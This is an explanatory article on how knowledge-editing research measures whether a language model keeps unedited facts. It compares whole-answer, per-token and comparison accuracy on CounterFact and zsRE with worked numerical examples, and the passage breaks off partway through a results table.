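# Whole-answer, per-token and comparison accuracy as measures of whether a language model keeps unedited facts after knowledge editing

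## What does it mean for an edit to leave other facts alone, and how is that tested?

Knowledge editing, which some authors call model editing, means changing selected facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A model learns its facts from text that contains mistakes and ends at a cut-off date, and retraining the model for every correction would cost far too much. In this literature, an editor is an algorithm that takes a trained model and a list of corrections and usually returns the same model with slightly different weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to text.

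*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that still names Theresa May as prime minister of the UK after Boris Johnson has taken office. A good edit makes the model answer "Boris Johnson" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and to rephrasings such as "Who is the UK PM?" It also leaves everything else unchanged, so a question about which team Messi plays for should get the same answer as before. These three goals are usually called, in order, efficacy (or reliability), generalization (or generality) and specificity (or locality), and specificity is the hardest to measure.

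Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, put all three goals into one equation. Write f for the pre-edit model, f* for the post-edit model and x for a question. Then an ideal edit gives:

- f*(x) = the new answer, if x asks for the edited fact in the original wording or in any equivalent one;
- f*(x) = f(x), if x asks about anything else.

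The second line does not mention the correct answer. Whatever the model answered before, it should answer afterwards.

Editing one fact can change a model's answers about others. Mitchell and colleagues corrected a small model's answer to "Who is the president of Mexico?" to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and the model then also named him as the vice president. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask the edited model about other facts and compare the results with reference answers. They score each result in one of three ways: whether the model produces the whole reference answer, what share of the answer's tokens it ranks first, or whether it gives the reference answer a higher probability than a chosen alternative.

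### Tokens, greedy decoding and teacher forcing

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a longer answer is a product. For a question q and a three-token answer y₁y₂y₃,

P(y₁y₂y₃ | q) = P(y₁ | q) × P(y₂ | q, y₁) × P(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂).

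Only the first factor depends on the question alone. Each later one depends also on the answer tokens that come before it.

Turning a model's probabilities into text requires a rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, appends it to the text, and repeats. Sampling instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question differently on two runs, which makes testing harder.

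*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, teacher forcing. The tester appends the reference answer to the question and runs the model over the whole string once, so the model writes nothing itself. At each position in the answer, the tester reads off the probabilities the model assigns given the question and the *true* earlier tokens, even if the model would have produced different ones.

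One of the standard datasets includes the question "When did the wave hill walk off end", with the reference answer "16 August 1975". The Wave Hill walk-off, a strike by Aboriginal stockmen in Australia, began on 23 August 1966. This example treats each word as one token and assumes that the model's rankings favour the date the strike began.

| Answer token | Greedy decoding: text so far | Ranked first | Teacher forcing: text so far | Ranked first |
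|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | question | 23 | question | 23 |
| 2 | question + "23" | August | question + "16" | August |
| 3 | question + "23 August" | 1966 | question + "16 August" | 1975 |

Greedy decoding yields "23 August 1966", a sensible answer to a different question. Under teacher forcing, the tester replaces the model's "23" with "16", and by the third position the model is completing another date. The weights are the same in both halves of the table, and only the text given to the model differs.

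Wan and colleagues note that most existing editing research uses teacher forcing, and they report their own results both with and without it. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) also uses teacher forcing for its main figures on whether edits took hold, but adds results from free generation because earlier work had found that teacher forcing can overstate an editor's performance.

### Neighbours and strangers

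There are far too many other facts to test them all, and the two most widely used datasets differ greatly in which ones they include.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the CounterFact dataset and an editor named ROME. CounterFact has 21,919 records. Each starts from a true fact, written as a subject, a relation and an object (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris), and the editor must replace the object with a false one, such as Rome. The new object is deliberately false so that it starts out improbable. If an edit only corrects a mistake, the model may already have given the right answer a fair probability, leaving the editor little to change.

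Each record has ten neighbourhood prompts to test specificity. To make them, Meng and colleagues searched WikiData, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation and the same original object. They put these subjects into hand-written sentence templates and sampled ten of the results. For example, one record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its neighbourhood prompts cover organisations that include the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society and the football club Gençlerbirliği, whose headquarters should stay in Ankara after the edit. Experiments with many simultaneous edits often use a version of the dataset named Multi-CounterFact, or MCF.

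The older dataset, zsRE, began in 2017 as a question-answering dataset, and editing researchers later adapted it. Its edits insert true answers. In one record, the edit is that the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service in 1958, and the record includes a rephrasing of the question. It tests specificity with a single further question, the one about the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike unrelated to the tank. Mitchell and colleagues added these unrelated questions, drawing them at random from either zsRE itself or Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset, depending on which of the two the model had trained on.

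Meng and colleagues preferred neighbours to random facts because of how models represent subjects. A model represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors of related subjects tend to lie close together. An edit that changes the model's response to one vector is therefore more likely to disturb its response to a nearby one. For example, the new answer about the Eiffel Tower should be more likely to appear when the model is asked about the Louvre than when it is asked about an Australian strike.

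Their results fit this. They applied plain fine-tuning, which is further training on the new fact alone, to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The damage looked slight on zsRE, where accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 24.2% to 23.2%. It looked severe on CounterFact, where the share of neighbourhood prompts for which the model preferred the original answer to the new one fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

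The two percentages are not directly comparable, though, because they come from different scores and because one dataset inserts truths and the other falsehoods. Jeong and colleagues remove the first difference by scoring both datasets on how well the edited model keeps its original predictions on other prompts. They made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct using LocFT-BF, a recent fine-tuning method. The score, which is 100 by definition before editing, dropped to 51.2 on zsRE and 1.9 on CounterFact. Part of that gap may still come from the difference between true and false edits, but the gap is very large and in the direction that Meng and colleagues predicted.

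Random questions can still detect severe damage to a model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used ROME to make 10,000 zsRE edits one after another in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Accuracy on the unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. Such questions are much worse at detecting an edit that makes the model place the Louvre in Rome but leaves its other facts unchanged.

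### How editors limit the damage

The same paper introduced MEMIT, an editor that can make thousands of edits at once and that keeps side effects down by means of a penalty. MEMIT works on weight matrices in several of the model's layers. To each such matrix W it adds a change Δ, and it picks the Δ that makes the following sum as small as possible (the notation is that of Liu and colleagues):

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

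In the first term, kᵢ is the vector that represents the subject of the i-th edited fact, and mᵢ is the output that would lead the model to the new answer. The term is small when the edits succeed. In the second term, the kⱼ are vectors produced by other text, in practice a large sample of Wikipedia, and Δkⱼ is the amount by which the edit changes the layer's response to them. The number λ sets how heavily these changes are penalised, and a typical value is 15,000. Meng and colleagues found that a higher λ preserves more of the model's original behaviour, but the edits succeed less often and carry over less well to rephrasings. Researchers can therefore test a specificity score by lowering λ, since a good score should fall. Liu and colleagues later ran this experiment with values of λ from 150 to 1.5 million.

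Other editors apply the penalty to the model's output instead of to a layer inside it. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, is trained to keep the KL divergence between the pre-edit and post-edit models small on unrelated inputs. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are equal. KLOD uses a related penalty.

### True facts and retained facts

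All these penalties tie the post-edit model to the pre-edit model, including its errors. The test questions usually take their reference answers from the dataset instead. Meng and colleagues took CounterFact's original answers from WikiData, and zsRE's unrelated questions come with annotated answers. These answers are meant to be facts about the world, and a given model may not have produced them before the edit.

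Language models often don't give the answer that a specificity test looks for, even before they are edited. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 specificity questions from each dataset, and used gpt-5-nano to judge whether each response agreed in substance with the dataset's answer. About 51% did on MCF and only about 33% on zsRE, so for about two thirds of the zsRE questions, the model had not given the expected answer in the first place and editing could not preserve it.

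A model *holds* a fact if it gives that answer when asked, whether or not the answer is true. In an example from Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL initially held that the physicist Robert Millikan was an astronomer. They then edited in the false claim that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. After the edit, the model placed Millikan in medicine too under two of the editors they compared, KE and MEND, but kept him in astronomy under ROME. ROME's result was the correct one for specificity, because the edit was not about Millikan. Yet an answer key that lists him under physics marks all three outputs wrong, so it cannot be used to distinguish ROME from the two editors that changed the model's answer about him.

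The question about Mexico's vice president is a similar case. The small model gave the wrong name before the edit and a different wrong name after it, so its accuracy on that question stayed at zero even though its answer changed. Wan and colleagues object to measuring accuracy against dataset answers because it misses changes to what the model already had wrong.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose a model gives the wrong date for the Wave Hill walk-off, then gives the right date after someone edits the commissioning year of a tank. Accuracy goes up, but the model has not retained this fact, because it did not hold it before the edit. The new correct answer is a side effect of the edit.

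## How is each of the three scores computed?

One question can illustrate all three calculations. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an edit changes a model's answer about where Watts Humphrey works from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mike also works at the Illinois Institute of Technology, but the edit is not about him. The test question is "Where does Mike work?" and the reference answer is "Illinois Institute of Technology". The rival answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", because that is the answer most likely to carry over from Humphrey to Mike.

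The table gives invented probabilities for the edited model under teacher forcing. Each word counts as one token.

| Position | Reference token | Probability | Ranked first? | Rival token | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illinois | 0.30 | no ("Chicago" has 0.35) | Massachusetts | 0.10 |
| 2 | Institute | 0.60 | yes | Institute | 0.90 |
| 3 | of | 0.99 | yes | of | 0.99 |
| 4 | Technology | 0.95 | yes | Technology | 0.98 |
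| Product | | 0.169 | | | 0.087 |

At the first position, many other words share the remaining 0.25, and none of them has more than a few hundredths.

In the formulas, N is the number of questions in the test set. Question i is qᵢ, and its reference answer yᵢ has nᵢ tokens. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

**Sample-level accuracy** (S-accuracy) is the share of questions on which the model produces the whole reference answer:

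S = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[g(qᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here g(qᵢ) is the text the model generates under greedy decoding. For Mike's question, that text begins with "Chicago", so the question scores 0.

A model that answers "Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago" has produced all four reference tokens in the right order, followed by extra text. The tester has to decide whether the extra text affects the score. If only the first nᵢ tokens count, the tester doesn't need to generate any text, because greedy decoding reproduces the reference answer if and only if every reference token ranks first under teacher forcing. If the first token ranks first, greedy decoding picks it, so the text before the second position is the same under both methods, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. Let hᵢₜ be 1 if the t-th reference token ranks first under teacher forcing, and 0 otherwise. Then a question's sample-level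 score is the product hᵢ₁ × hᵢ₂ × ... over all its reference tokens.

**Token-level accuracy** (T-accuracy) uses the same zeros and ones but averages them:

T = (Σᵢ Σₜ hᵢₜ) / (Σᵢ nᵢ)

The numerator counts the reference tokens that rank first, and the denominator counts all reference tokens in the test set. Mike's question has the values 0, 1, 1 and 1, so it scores 3/4, or 75%.

**Comparison accuracy** (C-accuracy) needs the rival answer, rᵢ:

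C = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[P(yᵢ | qᵢ) > P(rᵢ | qᵢ)]

The tester runs the model twice, once on the question followed by the reference and once on the question followed by the rival, and multiplies the token probabilities in each answer. The reference gets 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.169 and the rival gets 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.087. The reference is more probable, so the question scores 1. The word "Chicago" does not affect the score, although it is a more probable first word than "Illinois" or "Massachusetts".

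The model therefore scores 0% on whole-answer accuracy, 75% on per-token accuracy and 100% on comparison accuracy for the same question. The scores differ only because one token is wrong.

### Where the scores came from

In 2021, Mitchell and colleagues trained MEND with a KL-divergence penalty but reported its side effects using a simpler measure called drawdown, which is how much worse the edited model does than the original on the rest of the dataset. They measured drawdown as the fall in accuracy for question answering, and as the rise in perplexity (a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts real text) for models that continue a text. An edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity by an average of 0.125 with plain fine-tuning and 0.031 with MEND.

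Drawdown is a difference between two averages, so gains and losses cancel. If an edit breaks 50 correct answers out of 1,000 and repairs 50 wrong ones, drawdown is zero. Similar cancellation may have occurred in the MEND experiments. On T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, all four editors compared, including plain fine-tuning, had a drawdown below 0.001. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that the model had not finished learning to answer questions, so each edit also gave it a little extra training.

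They could not compute the KL divergence exactly, because it would have required a sum over every possible answer. When training MEND, they used an approximation:

KL ≈ (1/n) Σₜ KL(P(· | q, y₁...yₜ₋₁) ‖ P*(· | q, y₁...yₜ₋₁))

P is the pre-edit model, P* is the post-edit model, and y is the dataset's answer to the unrelated question q. In one record, q is "To which fictional work does Dennis Rickman belong in?" and y is "EastEnders", a British soap opera. A training penalty compared the two models' probabilities at each token of "EastEnders" under teacher forcing, but this comparison was not reported as a score.

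Comparison accuracy was introduced with ROME and CounterFact in 2022 as the neighbourhood score. The ROME experiments also reported a neighbourhood magnitude, which is the probability of the original object minus that of the new one, averaged over the prompts. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original object the higher probability on 78.1% of the prompts, but the average difference was only 5.0 percentage points. After plain fine-tuning, the average was −6.2 points.

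Later that year, Meng and colleagues gave formal definitions for both datasets in an appendix to the MEMIT paper. They kept the neighbourhood score but dropped the magnitude, so the size of the margin no longer affects the result. They also combined efficacy, generalization and specificity into one number using the harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply.

The harmonic mean makes zsRE results look worse than they are, because unedited GPT-J has a specificity of only 27.0% on zsRE. An editor that succeeded on every edit and every rephrasing, and left the answers to unrelated questions unchanged, would get a combined score of 3 / (1/100 + 1/100 + 1/27.0), which is 52.6. MEMIT's three values after 10,000 edits were 96.7, 89.7 and 26.6, for a combined score of about 51, within two points of what a perfect edit would get.

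### Why zsRE has no comparison accuracy

Comparison accuracy needs a second answer, but zsRE's unrelated questions come with only one. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) reviews how researchers score four editing datasets and finds that only CounterFact consistently includes alternative answers.

Using the edit's new answer as the rival, as CounterFact does, would usually make the test far too easy on zsRE. For example, the question about Dennis Rickman belongs to the record of an edit about Mount Andrews, and that edit's new answer is "South America". Even a badly damaged model would probably assign "EastEnders" a higher probability than "South America" as the name of a fictional work. The comparison works on CounterFact because both answers are of the right kind, such as two cities or two employers.

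Researchers therefore report token-level accuracy in the column where a CounterFact table has comparison accuracy. Liu and colleagues justify the substitution by saying that both scores average the successes at each position under teacher forcing. This isn't quite true of comparison accuracy, which also uses teacher forcing but marks each question as a single success or failure, regardless of whether any token ranks first.

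The substitution puts very different numbers under the same heading. Before any editing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a comparison accuracy of 89.3% on MCF and a token-level accuracy of 38.5% on zsRE. The two datasets use different questions and different scores, so the gap is not evidence that the model knows more about one than the other. It also would not make sense to average the two columns, or to treat a two-point fall in one as equal to a two-point fall in the other.

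### The published formula and the computed number

The formula that Meng and colleagues give for specificity on zsRE does not describe token-level accuracy. In the notation used here, it is the average over all questions of

1[yᵢ = argmaxₓ P(x | qᵢ)]

where argmax stands for the x with the highest probability. If x can be any answer, a question counts as correct only when the complete reference answer is more probable than every other possible answer. The formula for edit success in the MEND paper has the same form.

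This score would be very strict, and nobody could compute it by brute force, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings. Greedy decoding is a substitute that takes far less computation, but it can miss the most probable string. In the example about Mike, suppose that no word after "Chicago" has a probability above 0.4. Then no four-token answer that starts with "Chicago" can have a probability above 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14, which is less than the 0.169 of "Illinois Institute of Technology". The other first words are too improbable to do better. The reference is therefore the most probable four-token answer, and the question counts as a success under the formula, but greedy decoding gets the first word wrong.

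In practice, researchers seem to compute token-level accuracy instead of either of these. According to Pohl and colleagues, the standard zsRE evaluation checks the target answer token by token, so a question with three of its four answer tokens ranked first scores 0.75. All the versions give the same score for a one-token answer, but many zsRE answers are longer. The formula's notation suits one-token answers best, since elsewhere in the MEMIT paper an x with a subscript stands for a single token.

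The published numbers are consistent with token-by-token scoring. The ROME experiments gave a zsRE specificity of 24.2% for unedited GPT-2 XL. Liu and colleagues later measured the same model both ways and got 24.9% for token-level accuracy and 0% for sample-level accuracy. If the ROME figure had been the share of complete answers, it should have been close to zero. The difference between 24.2% and 24.9% is about what one would expect from different samples, since the ROME experiments used 10,000 records and Liu and colleagues used 2,000. Pohl and colleagues got 23.9% with token-by-token scoring and 4.9% when they looked for the expected answer in generated text, although their averages include questions about the edits themselves.

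The margins of error are further evidence. Meng and colleagues give the zsRE specificity of unedited GPT-J as 27.0%, plus or minus 0.5 points, from 10,000 records. If each question could score only 0 or 1, the usual 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 10,000) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9 points. Partial credit brings the scores of individual questions closer to the average, which makes the margin narrower. A margin of 0.5 is hard to explain if every answer was simply right or wrong, and easy to explain if some of them scored a half or three quarters.

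The same formula has a second mismatch, because it averages over neighbourhood prompts but the zsRE test uses unrelated questions. GPT-J's score of 27% means that about 27% of the answer tokens to unrelated questions rank first when the model is also given the correct earlier tokens. Someone who relied on the appendix alone would conclude that GPT-J correctly answers 27% of questions about closely related subjects, which is a much stronger claim about what the model can do. Any later paper that compares its zsRE results with these has to use the same calculation.

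### When the two answers differ in length

Comparison accuracy can also be computed in more than one way. Probabilities of long answers are tiny, so programs usually add the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of multiplying their probabilities. A tester can compare the two answers' sums directly, or first divide each sum by the number of tokens in that answer. Dividing gives the average log-probability, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n probabilities).

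If both answers have the same number of tokens, the two methods rank them in the same order. "Illinois Institute of Technology" has a geometric mean of 0.64 and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" has 0.54, so the reference again scores higher. But many pairs of answers differ in length, and the two methods can rank those differently.

One CounterFact record changes the position of the American football player Percy Snow from linebacker to goaltender. One of its neighbourhood prompts is "Clay Matthews Jr. plays as", whose answer should still be "linebacker". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "linebacker" is a single token with a probability of 0.2, while "goaltender" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9.

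| Method | "linebacker" | "goaltender" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −1.61 | −2.51 | linebacker |
| Same, as a product | 0.2 | 0.081 | linebacker |
| Average log-probability | −1.61 | −0.84 | goaltender |
| Same, as a geometric mean | 0.2 | 0.43 | goaltender |

By the first method, the model has kept the fact about Clay Matthews Jr. By the second, the edit has overwritten it.

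The product of the token probabilities has a clear meaning, since it is the probability that the model would write exactly this answer if it sampled its text from its own probabilities. However, it tends to favour short answers, because each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1. A long name can score lower than a short one just because there are more points where the model might have phrased it differently.

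The geometric mean removes this penalty but can easily overcorrect. Suppose an answer's first token has a probability of 0.1 and the remaining tokens are certain once the first is in place. The product of the probabilities is 0.1 however many tokens the answer has, but the geometric mean is 0.1 for one token, 0.32 for two, 0.46 for three and 0.56 for four. The model is equally likely to give the answer in each case, and the geometric mean rises only because the vocabulary splits the answer into more tokens.

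These effects may not average out over a large test set. All ten neighbourhood prompts in a CounterFact record have the same two answers, so a difference in length shifts all ten results in the same direction. It has the opposite effect on efficacy, because the new answer should be more probable than the original on the edited fact but less probable on the neighbourhood prompts. If averaging over tokens favours the new answer because it is longer, the edit will look more successful and less specific, even though the model is the same.

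Published descriptions differ on which method to use. Meng and colleagues give a formula that compares the probabilities of complete answers, which implies multiplying the token probabilities, and Pohl and colleagues likewise describe comparing the likelihoods of entire sequences. Liu and colleagues describe both methods. In their main text, they compare the "average token likelihood" of the two answers, or equivalently their cross-entropy, which is the average log-probability with its sign reversed. In their appendix, they say to multiply the token probabilities. "Average token likelihood" could also mean the ordinary average of the probabilities, which would be 0.63 for "goaltender", but the mention of cross-entropy suggests that they did not intend this.

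### Averaging over tokens or over questions

For token-level accuracy, the unclear step comes at the end, when the tester turns thousands of zeros and ones into a percentage. The formula given above for T pools all the tokens in the test set, and Liu and colleagues define the score in this way, as the proportion of correct tokens in the dataset. Pohl and colleagues describe a different order of work. They first average within each question and then average over the questions:

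T′ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ hᵢₜ

Mike's question by itself scores 75% under either formula. The formulas give different results for a test set of two questions where the model gets a one-token answer wrong and a four-token answer right. Four of the five tokens are correct, so T is 80%. The two questions score 0 and 1, so T′ is 50%.

If the model instead gets the short answer right and every token of the long one wrong, T falls to 20% while T′ stays at 50%. Sample-level accuracy, S, is 50% in both cases. On any single question, the token-level score is at least as high as the sample-level score, since an answer with every token right gets full marks under both. Over a whole test set, however, the pooled score T can be lower than S, although T′ cannot.

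The difference between the two versions has a simple form. Write tᵢ for the share of correct tokens in question i and n̄ for the average answer length. Then

T − T′ = Cov(nᵢ, tᵢ) / n̄

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when longer answers tend to have a higher share of correct tokens and negative when they tend to have a lower one. If answer length and accuracy are unrelated, the two versions agree. In practice, T is probably the higher of the two on most datasets, because the later words of a long name are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, as "of" and "Technology" are after "Institute".

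The choice also changes how large the damage from an edit appears. Suppose the unedited model gets both answers in the small test set right, and after an edit it gets only the one-token answer wrong. The pooled score drops by 20 points, and the average over questions drops by 50. If the edited model instead gets every token of the four-token answer wrong and the one-token answer right, the pooled score drops by 80 points, and the average over questions again drops by 50. Two papers could therefore both report "token-level accuracy" for the same edit to the same model and give different figures for the damage.

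## What does a single wrong token do to each score?

Suppose a reference answer has n tokens and the model ranks all but one of them first. Sample-level accuracy gives the question 0. Token-level accuracy gives it (n − 1)/n, which is 50% for a two-token answer, 75% for four tokens and 90% for ten. Comparison accuracy may not change.

On any one question, the sample-level score is the product of the token marks h₁ to hₙ, each 0 or 1, and the token-level score is their average, so

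h₁ × h₂ × ... × hₙ ≤ (h₁ + h₂ + ... + hₙ) / n

The two sides are equal only when the tokens are all right or all wrong, which is always the case for a one-token answer.

The choice between these two scores therefore matters much more on some datasets than on others. Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits each on zsRE and CounterFact. The new answer had more than one token in 77.1% of the zsRE edits, compared with 1.3% of the CounterFact edits.

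A second wrong token in an n-token answer lowers token-level accuracy by another 1/n but leaves sample-level accuracy at 0. An answer with one wrong token therefore gets the same sample-level score as an answer with every token wrong.

### Where greedy decoding and teacher forcing part ways

The product of the marks gives the right sample-level score only if greedy decoding reproduces the reference answer y₁...yₙ in exactly those cases where every reference token ranks first under teacher forcing. One direction of this equivalence is clear, because if every token ranks first, greedy decoding picks them one after another.

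Conversely, suppose greedy decoding reproduces the answer, so that its first n tokens, g₁...gₙ, are the same as y₁...yₙ. At each position t, greedy decoding picks the most probable token given the question and g₁...gₜ₋₁. These earlier tokens are the true ones, so the probabilities under teacher forcing are the same, which means yₜ is the most probable token at every position and every mark is 1.

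The one exception is a tie, when two tokens share the highest probability. The proof still works if both tests break ties by the same rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

The model also makes its first mistake at the same position under both methods, because its input is the same up to that point. After the mistake, greedy decoding continues from the wrong token, while teacher forcing replaces it with the right one. Teacher forcing is therefore lenient only if the score gives credit for tokens after the first mistake. It does not raise a score that requires every token to be right.

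The usual terms can hide whether a score gives partial credit. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), a study of edits that change a model's answers without replacing what it had learned, describes "exact match with teacher forcing" as a setting that inflates results. But a true exact match over the length of the answer gives the same result with or without teacher forcing, so the inflation must come from partial credit or from text that the model adds after the answer. *SUIT* (2025), which presents another editor, more clearly calls the usual zsRE score "token-level partial credit".

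A model can earn high partial credit on a long text that it cannot reproduce in full. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for passages that a 7-billion-parameter model had memorised. The search used teacher forcing to find 6,831 candidates, each 20 tokens long, in which the model's predictions overlapped heavily with the true text. When the model generated the passages itself by greedy decoding, it reproduced only 336 (about 5%) in full. The median passage had just two correct tokens before the first mistake. Answers in editing datasets are much shorter, so fewer tokens after a mistake can earn credit.

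A check of only the next token can show an improvement when the generated text gets worse. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports attempts to improve a small image-and-text model by changing its weights directly. Most attempts used a simulator that computed an edit's effect on the next token exactly but could not compute what the model would write after the first changed token. On an Arabic handwriting task, one edit improved the results under teacher forcing but lowered the score for generated text by 0.012.

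### How far apart the two scores can be

Suppose each token of a four-token answer ranks first with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The expected token-level accuracy is 80%, and the expected sample-level accuracy is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

Now suppose a second model ranks the first token top with probability 0.1 and each of the other three with probability 0.9. Token-level accuracy is (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4, or 70%. Sample-level accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9³, or 7%. The second model looks slightly worse than the first on token-level accuracy and almost six times worse on sample-level accuracy.

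The token-level figures do not depend on the assumption of independence, but the sample-level figures do. Take 100 four-token answers and a token-level accuracy of 80%, so that 80 of the 400 tokens are wrong. If the wrong tokens are all in different answers, 80 answers fail and sample-level accuracy is 20%. If they are concentrated in 20 answers that are wrong throughout, only those 20 fail and sample-level accuracy is 80%. In general, if every answer in the test set has n tokens,

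1 − n(1 − T) ≤ S ≤ T

where S is sample-level accuracy and T is token-level accuracy. If the left side is negative, the lower limit is 0. The table gives the possible values of S when T is 80%.

| Tokens per answer | Lowest possible S | S if tokens are independent | Highest possible S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 8 | 0% | 17% | 80% |

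A token-level score near 100% guarantees a high sample-level score if the answers are short. For example, if the token-level score is 99% and the answers have four tokens, the sample-level score is at least 96%. A middling token-level score guarantees very little, since the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 38.5% on zsRE could occur with a sample-level score of zero if the answers have two or more tokens.

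### The token that carries the fact

Token-level accuracy gives every token the same weight, but some tokens reveal much more about the model's knowledge. In the example from Liu and colleagues, the Illinois Institute of Technology and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology differ only in their first word, so that word determines whether the model correctly identifies where Mike works. Under teacher forcing, the tester then supplies "Illinois" whatever the model predicted, which makes the remaining words easy to predict. A model that would have written "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" gets the fact wrong but still scores 75%.

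The first token often identifies the answer, because most names become easier to predict after it. But "University of Chicago" and "University of Michigan" start with the same two words, so only the last word distinguishes them. If each word is one token, a model that confuses the two universities still gets a per-token accuracy of 67%.

If only one token in an n-token answer depends on knowing the fact and the others are easy to predict, a wrong answer has a per-token accuracy of (n − 1)/n. A wrong one-token answer such as "linebacker" therefore scores 0, while a wrong long name can still get most of the credit. As a result, a test set with longer answers can give a higher per-token score for the same amount of knowledge.

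The way a model splits words into tokens has the same effect. Suppose one model treats "Illinois" as a single token and another splits it into "Ill" and "inois". Once the tester has supplied "Ill", "inois" is almost certain to rank first. With the split, a model that wrongly starts with "Massachusetts" would score 4/5 instead of 3/4, although its answer is the same. Comparing token-level scores between models with different vocabularies is therefore risky.

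Sample-level accuracy also depends on answer length, because each additional token is another chance to fail. If each correct token ranks first with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the model gets 81% of four-token answers completely right but only 66% of eight-token answers. But splitting "Illinois" into two tokens would barely affect this score, because the extra token is almost never the only one that fails.

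### Comparison accuracy can move either way

Even a large change in the model's answer can leave comparison accuracy unaffected. Suppose an edit makes the model much more likely to answer "Chicago" when asked where Mike works. "Chicago" now has a probability of 0.90 as the first word, "Illinois" has 0.03 and "Massachusetts" has 0.01, and the later words keep the invented probabilities used earlier. Then

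- "Illinois Institute of Technology" has 0.03 × 0.60 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.017;
- "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" has 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.009.

The reference answer still ranks above the rival answer, so the question scores 1. The model's own answer almost always differs from both, but the test compares only these two.

Conversely, a model can generate exactly the right answer and still fail the comparison. Suppose the reference answer and a rival have two tokens each. The reference's first token is the most probable, at 0.4, and the rival's first token has a probability of 0.3. After the reference's first token, its second token is also the most probable, at 0.4. After the rival's first token, its second token has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the reference answer, so sample-level and token-level accuracy are both 100%. But the reference has a total probability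 of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the rival has 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so comparison accuracy is 0. Averaging the log-probabilities would not change the result, because the two answers have the same length.

This cannot happen if both answers are single tokens, since the top-ranked token is more probable than any other. It is also unlikely for a long name that becomes predictable after its first word, because the total probability of a rival that starts with a different token cannot exceed the probability of that token. In the example, the reference would certainly have outscored the rival if its second token had a probability above 0.75 (0.3/0.4).

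Comparison accuracy can also change while every token keeps its rank. In the original example about Mike, "Institute" has a probability of 0.60 after "Illinois". Suppose an edit lowers this to 0.30, but "Institute" is still the most probable word in that position. Token-level accuracy stays at 75% and sample-level accuracy at 0. The reference answer's total falls from 0.169 to 0.085, just below the rival's 0.087, so the question now fails the comparison.

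For answers of more than one token, neither comparison accuracy nor sample-level accuracy is the stricter test, because a model can pass either one and fail the other.

### How much credit goes to wrong answers in practice

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the usual test overstates the success of edits. They built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 records, from three collections of ordinary questions. One edit teaches the model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. They used only questions that the unedited model had got wrong, and tested up to six editors on each of three models. The usual test gave success rates of about 96%, but in a more realistic test the average for Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5%.

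They describe each test as a combination of four modules:

| Module | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the question alone | the question after a short task instruction |
| Generation | teacher forcing | greedy decoding from the model's own text |
| End of output | the length of the reference answer | a natural stop, such as a full stop or a new line |
| Marking | share of matching tokens | another language model judges the answer right or wrong |

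The usual test is token-level accuracy. Yang and colleagues changed each module separately to see what it contributes, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions and making each edit to a fresh copy of the model. Their results form a sequence in which each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. All figures are for *edited* facts.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
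| Usual editing test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| With a task instruction | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
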